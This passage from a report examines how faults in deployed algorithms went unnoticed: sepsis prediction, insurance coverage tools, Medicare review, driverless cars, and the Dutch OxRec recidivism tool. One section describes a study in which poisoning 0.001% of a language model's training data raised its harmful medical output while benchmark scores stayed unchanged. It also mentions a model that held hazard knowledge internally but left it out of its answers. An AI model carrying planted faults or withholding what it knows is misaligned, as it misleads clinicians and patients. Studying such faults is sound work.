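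Their results also show that an overall figure can overstate a model's performance. Under the definition Epic had used for training, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits, but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below a seriously ill patient. It is harder, and more useful, to tell which of the people sick enough to be admitted will develop sepsis.

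According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. By then the fault was public and a better version existed, so secrecy can no longer explain why they were using it.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers also use AI to help decide which care to pay for. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which insures older Americans through Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme.

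In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of its insurance contracts. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. According to the complaint, as recounted by Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth has said since the suit began that the tool is a guide to planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

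The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from this suit. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Even if both figures are correct, the error rate can't be calculated from them. Suppose patients appeal 200 of an insurer's 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. The error rate is 0.18% if all the unappealed denials were right, and 90% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate should be below 90%, but the appeal figures aren't enough to determine how far below.

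Reversal rates are also high in Medicare Advantage generally. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, notes that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These figures suggest that many denials are wrong, but they include decisions made without any algorithm and do not show that nH Predict is worse than the alternative.

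In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed some of the claims against UnitedHealth to go ahead and dismissed others (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The surviving claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial*). In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.

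In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settled a further dispute over documents. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealth must hand over its claims policies back to January 2017, the names of the staff involved in denials for 300 members, and everything that analyses or discusses nH Predict. The company must also produce the performance reviews and pay records of the staff who coordinate care.

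Those staff records may matter more than the formula. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected, and says that staff who missed it risked discipline. Even an accurate estimate of the average stay could do harm if managers treated it as a limit, since some patients need longer than average. An interpretable model would show how the software reached 19 days for a patient like Lokken, but not whether a coordinator felt free to approve a longer stay.

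The case is still in its preliminary stages. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent a nationwide class. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). No court has yet found that nH Predict made the decisions or that its estimates were wrong.

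### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Until recently, traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, required advance approval for very little care. According to Potter, it conducted fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, about one for every hundred people covered, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a trial of wider review in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run the trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, until the end of 2031.

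Under WISeR, technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can skip the advance request, but the claim then goes through review before Medicare pays it. CMS requires a qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse.

Critics, including doctors' groups and some members of Congress, object mainly to how CMS pays the companies. Each receives a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality, so it can gain from a wrongful refusal, at least if nobody appeals. This is not evidence that any company's software is faulty, but it gives companies a financial reason to investigate wrongful approvals, which reduce their income, but not wrongful refusals.

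CMS could get a much better estimate of how many refusals were wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, without seeing the first decision. Counting appeals cannot settle this question, for the same reason it cannot settle the dispute over nH Predict. If the doctors would have approved 30 out of 300, about 10% of unchallenged refusals were probably wrong. The review would require access to patients' files but not to the companies' code.

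### Medical language models

The faults described so far came from honest choices of target or data, or from the way an institution used a tool. Language models can also be corrupted by false text, because they learn from vast amounts of internet text that no one has checked. In January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that tested how little false text this takes. They replaced a small fraction of a standard training dataset with AI-generated medical misinformation and trained language models on the result.

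Replacing 0.001% of the training text made a model produce harmful medical statements more often. Yet the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have noticed the problem. Clinicians found the difference by reading the models' free-text answers. The researchers also built an automatic check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content.

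The experiment by Alber and colleagues shows that a test can miss a fault because of the form of its questions. A model that picks the right answer from a list may still include false statements when it writes advice. The researchers planted this fault on purpose, in models far smaller than those that companies now sell, so the experiment does not show that any commercial product is corrupted.

A model can also represent information internally that does not appear in its answers. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical model that registered more hazards internally than its answers reflected, with a gap of 53 percentage points. A doctor who saw only the answers might conclude that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Retraining it on more medical facts might do little good, because the model already contained the information but did not include it in its output.

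### Monitoring after approval

Most of these faults were found because researchers chose to look for them. Routine monitoring should have a better chance of finding them, but Konrad and colleagues point out that the documents for only 9% of approved AI devices provided for it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on reports of harm instead. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. Reporting works best when a device visibly breaks. If software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, nobody has a reason to file a report, and when the cancer appears two years later, few people will think to check the software's output. A risk score that is slightly too low for one group of patients, as in Obermeyer's study, produces no event to report.

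Some problems surface quickly. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions surgical systems with AI linked to patient injuries and recalls within months of approval. In 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they resemble an existing product, often without a trial on patients, so the first months of use may be their first real test.

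Some hospital software, including Epic's original sepsis model, has been sold without FDA clearance, which left each hospital to decide whether to test it. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with less money and fewer specialists were less likely to have done either.

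Wong and colleagues describe how even a hospital that monitors a sepsis model can overestimate its accuracy. Their definition of sepsis counts a patient only if a clinician has ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who does not have sepsis, and the hospital may then count that patient as a correct prediction. If a patient has sepsis but the model gives no alert and the doctor does not suspect it, the hospital records no case and therefore no miss.

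Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small in the four health systems they studied. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoided the first error because clinicians did not see the scores and so could not react to them. The four systems could not run a silent trial because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

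## Transport: which faults stayed hidden and what exposed them

A crash is much harder to overlook than a missed diagnosis. Police and insurers ask questions, and an automated car has usually recorded what happened. Faults in driving software can still last for months, because the company holds the recordings and a car can do something dangerous many times before it hits anyone.

### Uber in Tempe

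On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted Herzberg. Its 2019 report gives this sequence:

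| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
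| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Instead, it switched between other labels. The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path but ignored them whenever the label changed, so it kept treating Herzberg as a newly detected object.

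When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking would have stopped it in less than 30 metres, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After that delay, the car had time only to sound an alert and begin slowing down. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down at a phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

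The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, the agency also examined state and federal policies on testing. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The program followed its design, which rested on a false assumption about where people walk. Finding this fault did not require understanding a neural network. Anyone who read the assumption in a design document could have seen the danger, and a test with a dummy crossing mid-block would probably have revealed it. Outsiders could do neither because Arizona did not require Uber to show how its software worked before testing it on public roads.

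### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate traced the second movement to the collision-detection software, which had wrongly registered a side impact. The car was programmed to get out of traffic after a side impact. That is usually sensible, but the software had not recognised that a person was under the car.

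Cruise's staff knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They met several regulators that day and planned to play the full video but not to describe the dragging aloud. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw no footage after the car's first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The company also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

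On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it said the company had misrepresented their safety. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information
- $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for crash reports that omitted the dragging
- $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report

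The suspension harmed Cruise far more than the fines. Cruise recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators.

The collision software had a fault, but Cruise's engineers could see its effect on video within hours. Regulators lacked the same information for days because people at Cruise did not tell them, and a more interpretable model would not have changed that.

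### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its best-documented fault has apparently injured nobody but has been much harder to end. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a federal investigation on 17 October. The opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident, but NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

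The school district in Austin, Texas, had footage of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses before it noticed the pattern. All 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the camera system had been ticketing Waymo all along. But no bus driver had reported a Waymo car, and the district reviewed its footage only after the Atlanta case, a district police official told FOX 7 Austin in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The review found 19 violations between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November.

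In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A version released in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

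This comes close to misalignment. The software detected the bus and the need to stop, but gave a minor aim priority over the children's safety. A feature meant to help buses made the cars break the law around them, although the update had changed a different part of the software.

By Waymo's account, its monitoring picked up the first case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. That is fast compared with the six years or more for which a hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. But Waymo's explanation may not cover every violation. The new version reached most cars in mid-September, but Austin's cameras had recorded violations since the first week of term. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports cases in Atlanta going back to May. Waymo linked 12 citations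 to the fault, all from 25 September or later, so its count leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 violations.

The dates bear on a dilemma that the safety engineer Phil Koopman poses in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. If the behaviour was old, Waymo should have caught it before outsiders did. If it was new, the cars' safe miles on earlier software were a poor guide to how they would behave on the new version. The recall report supports the second possibility. By July 2025 the cars had driven more than 100 million miles, and one update introduced a fault that this record could not have predicted.

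### A fix that did not end the violations

Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November 2025. It told the Austin district on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that. The district demanded that Waymo's cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

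Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because all of them happened by 14 November, three days before the last cars received it. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24. The NTSB had opened its own investigation and later added a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

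In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the nine school months after it, the rate would have fallen from ten a month to about three, while the fleet was growing. The filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate the real rates.

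Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is some evidence of progress in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but much weaker evidence about places without them, where a violation is usually discovered only if a bystander films it. Koopman thinks the cameras are the main reason most of the reports came from Austin.

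### The remote worker who answered "No"

One of the violations after the fix had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next. Three human drivers went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

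The software stopped that morning for a bus that five human drivers passed, and it might well have stayed there if the worker had answered correctly. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained the worker's mistake. Carelessness, a poor video image or a badly designed question could have caused it, and each would need a different remedy. A software update that corrects how the driving software ranks goals would not prevent any of these problems.

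Waymo, Tesla and five other companies all refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their remote staff step in, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Markey's 2026 report also found that only Waymo used remote staff overseas, and that a substantial share of Waymo's remote staff had no US driving licence. Communication delays between cars and remote staff varied widely, and each company set its own safety limit for them.

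Knowing how often cars make these requests would help outsiders judge the risk. If a fleet asked 10,000 questions a day and workers answered 99.9% of them correctly, ten cars a day would act on a wrong answer. At 100 questions a day, that would happen about once every ten days. The frequency also affects how well a fleet copes when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and some blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo said that its cars could handle dark traffic lights but sometimes asked a person to confirm, and that the requests had arrived faster than staff could answer them.

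### California's freeway order

In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*) after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones.

The problem came back that autumn. Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police vehicles forming a rolling roadblock.

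On 11 November the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo's taxis kept running on ordinary streets.

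Waymo also issued two recalls that month, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for a fault, already corrected, that made cars move off when a police officer had signalled them to stop. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting remedy for that problem, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

California's order requires Waymo to provide enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). When its cars had trouble with school buses, Waymo announced a fix and kept driving, so the school district had to rely on its cameras to find out whether the fix worked.

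### Tesla's crash data

Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA generally include a description of each event, which outsiders can check against other evidence. Tesla has released much less, though its driver assistance software runs on millions of privately owned cars and the company began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. Throughout 2025, Tesla had NHTSA black out the descriptions in its crash reports as confidential business information. When the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for more of the crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to compare versions of its software. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

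Tesla does not know about every crash involving its cars. In April 2024 NHTSA finished an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and found that the company mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. If Tesla counted only airbag crashes and someone compared that count with all police-reported crashes, its cars would appear more than five times safer than average even if they were no safer. The investigation had already led to a recall of about two million cars. NHTSA then opened a query into the recall remedy after at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received it.

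A lawsuit uncovered crash data that Tesla had failed to produce. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for a phone and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find the car's record of the moments before the crash. The plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered evidence from the car's computer that the car had sent this record to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found the record on its servers and denied deliberately hiding it.

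In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The plaintiffs' main complaint was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and oversold what it could do. Critics had said the same for years, and the verdict does not show that Autopilot had a hidden software fault. The case is better evidence of how hard it can be for outsiders to get crash data. A bereaved family had to hire an expert to take data off a chip to learn what Tesla had received on the night of the crash.

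### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's strong reply to its critics is that its cars crash much less often than people do. Its latest figure, from September 2026, is 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers notes. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo also told Austin parents its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. That is a reduction of about 92%.

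Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the method behind such comparisons in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They divided the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA by the miles its cars had driven without a human driver. For the human rate, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same cities. They adjusted for where the cars drove, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though there were too few of these to measure the reduction precisely.

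This is much better than comparing robotaxis with a national average. The main weakness is that Waymo's own staff carried out the study, but outsiders can see many of the same crash reports, and a separate study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re also found large reductions. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the human rate for those is partly an estimate. The paper covered ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo later had trouble, and it pooled miles from different software versions. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to say much about them.

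For the school buses, a more basic limit is that these studies count crashes, and Waymo reported none from that fault or from the closed freeway lanes. Its 95% figure would therefore be the same however many school buses its cars had passed illegally.

### What a good average says about one repeated fault

Even a fatal crash caused by the fault would only slightly reduce Waymo's measured safety advantage over human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars have one, which is 95% fewer. If a second Waymo crash killed a child beside a school bus, Waymo would still have 90% fewer. Parents in Austin could accept both figures and still object to a known fault that put their children at risk.

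Human drivers very often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's cameras led to more than 6,700 citations between August 2025 and early December, of which Waymo's 20 or so violations would make up about 0.3%. Whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers depends on their share of traffic near school buses. They were about three times better if that share was 1%, but three times worse if it was 0.1%. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. But Waymo said when it announced the recall that its fix had made its cars better than people around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

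Waymo's average crash rate does matter to whether it should have stopped driving during school hours. The district wanted the cars off the road for about eight hours a day. Some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who crash more often, so a pause could have caused more injuries than it prevented. This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal, but it assumes that the only choices were to withdraw the cars or carry on as before. Koopman points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking apps to route them around the buses. Either would have kept most of the benefit and reduced the risk from the fault. California's freeway order similarly stopped the cars only where they had repeatedly failed.

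The average is also more useful for judging a single collision than for judging a repeated violation. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Even an excellent driver will sometimes hit a child who runs out from behind a parked car, so it is reasonable to ask how often human drivers do, and at what speed. The NTSB is still investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly.

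In the school bus cases, the car had already stopped before it drove on. Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars encounter and how many they pass, for each software version, to settle whether they now do this less often than people.

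## Criminal justice: which faults stayed hidden and what exposed them

A wrong risk score is harder to notice than a crash. If a judge keeps a man in prison because software rated him high risk, nobody can observe whether he would have reoffended if released. If the judge releases a man with a predicted 20% risk and he reoffends, the score may still have been right, because a 20% risk means that about one in five such people will reoffend. A fault in such a tool shows up only when someone compares scores with outcomes for many people or checks the software itself. The Dutch probation service did neither for seven years after it introduced the risk tool OxRec.

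### OxRec's swapped formulas

Dutch probation officers advise judges and prosecutors about people suspected or convicted of crimes. From 2018 they had to complete the OxRec tool for every report, and they did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the tool in 2025 and published its findings in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

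OxRec has 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as age, past violence, income and drug use. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula converts the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind within two years, a chance below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 49% as medium, and 50% or more as high.

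The conversion formula differs for prisoners and for everyone else. The inspectors read the program's source code, compared it with the published research and found three defects, all present since 2018:

- The software applied the prisoners' formula to people who were not in prison, and the other formula to prisoners. It therefore overestimated the risk for people outside prison and underestimated it for prisoners.
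- It classed prisoners who had served less than six months as people who had not been in prison.
- In the calculation for reoffending of any kind, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users' scores were too low.

Two of these mistakes cancelled out for short-term prisoners. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners but, because of the swap, then gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would have made their scores wrong.

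The Dutch version also lacked two questions from the original. One was about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software scored everyone as having no such illness, so it underestimated the risk for people who had one. The probation service dropped the other question, about migration background, to avoid discrimination. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of the points for being a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the training data. This can be reasonable for estimating a large group's average risk, but it makes each individual's score slightly wrong. Because of these omissions and the coding defects, OxRec had never produced the prediction its developers intended.

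The swap and the wrong drug weight were software errors, not misalignment. Correcting them would not fix the model's other weaknesses. The developers had trained the model on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from the 2000s, but Dutch officers also used it on unconvicted suspects. Eleven of the 13 questions were defined differently in the two countries. For example, the Netherlands counted childcare and volunteering as work, while the Swedish data counted only paid work. When the developers tested the model on 15,401 Dutch people before its introduction, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated how many would reoffend, so the developers scaled every prediction down but did not retrain the model.

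### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate how much the defects and the missing questions mattered, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They scored each one both as the developers intended and as the Dutch software did.

| Result across all combinations | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
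| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

About 21% of combinations therefore fell in the wrong category for reoffending of any kind. The press release, reposted in English as the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounded this up to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". Both the rounding and the word "recommendations" are misleading. The inspectors simulated combinations and gave each one the same weight, however rare it is among real people, so the 21% does not mean that OxRec put some 9,000 people a year (21% of 43,500) in the wrong category.

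Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers at Oxford, thinks the inspectors overstated the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he says that the errors arose in the local software, without the developers' involvement, and that a simulation of 100,000 people showed an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%.

Both figures could be correct. Severe mental illness is recorded as yes or no, so half of all possible combinations describe someone who has it. Fazel says that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have severe mental illness. If the 100,000 simulated individuals resembled real offenders, that omission would have affected far fewer of them.

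The average error also depends on how it is calculated. For reoffending of any kind, scores were too low for 75% of the inspectors' combinations and too high for 25%. The average size of the error was about 5.2 points, but the average is about 2.1 points if overestimates cancel underestimates. For violent reoffending, the inspectors' own average error was about 0.9 points, close to Fazel's figure. In the statement, Fazel does not specify which kind of reoffending or average the figure refers to.

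A small average error can also hide large individual errors. If 90% of scores were exactly right and 10% were wrong by ten points, the average error would be one point, but many people in that 10% would be in the wrong category.

The probation service could probably find out how many real people had the wrong category by running the correct and incorrect versions on the answers it has collected since 2018. This would not show how many received different advice as a result, which the government considers impossible to establish. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that the advice always rested on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

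### Why a published formula did not prevent the error

OxRec meets most of the demands that critics make of COMPAS. Its developers published the weights and formulas in a scientific journal in 2019, and anyone who can use a calculator can follow them. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry notes that the results go to the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge. A defence lawyer could in principle have calculated a client's score by hand and found that it did not match the reported one.

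There is no sign that anyone noticed the swap. A lawyer who reads that a client has a 36% chance of reoffending has no reason to doubt the arithmetic, and probation officers could not see the weights in their own software. The journal article described the intended formula, so reading it would not have revealed a swap in the code. A programmer could have caught the error with a single test case whose correct answer was known, but the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had too few software tests to detect it. The service also did not check periodically whether the predictions came true. Since the swap lowered prisoners' scores and raised other people's, comparing predicted with actual reoffending in each group would probably have exposed it.

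Publication did help expose a different problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out, from the published list of questions alone, that one of OxRec's inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could stand in for ethnicity. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister that the neighbourhood score measured social and economic status. Neither tested whether the score also tracked ethnicity. The service added that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. Five years later the inspectors cited this small effect as a problem, because Dutch equality rules allow such an input only if it substantially improves the predictions, and one with so little effect probably does not.

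OxRec shows that an interpretable model can still have hidden faults. This does not refute Rudin, who never claimed that a readable formula removes the need for checking. Because OxRec was simple, the inspectors could find the defects, calculate the right answers and measure the difference within months. With a large neural network, they would have had no published formula to compare the code against. But someone still had to check, and nobody at the probation service was responsible for doing so.

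Officers were supposed to be the safeguard. They formed their own view of each person, compared it with OxRec's score, and had to give reasons if they disagreed. Their final judgement matched the tool's in 78% of cases, which might mean that OxRec was usually right or that officers deferred to it. The software asked for their judgement immediately after displaying the score, and a training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

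The inspectors warned the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. Asked in parliament why it had not stopped sooner, the state secretary, Van Bruggen, answered that a responsible pause required new working arrangements because so many officers relied on the tool (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). Officers now check one another's assessments instead. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the repairs.

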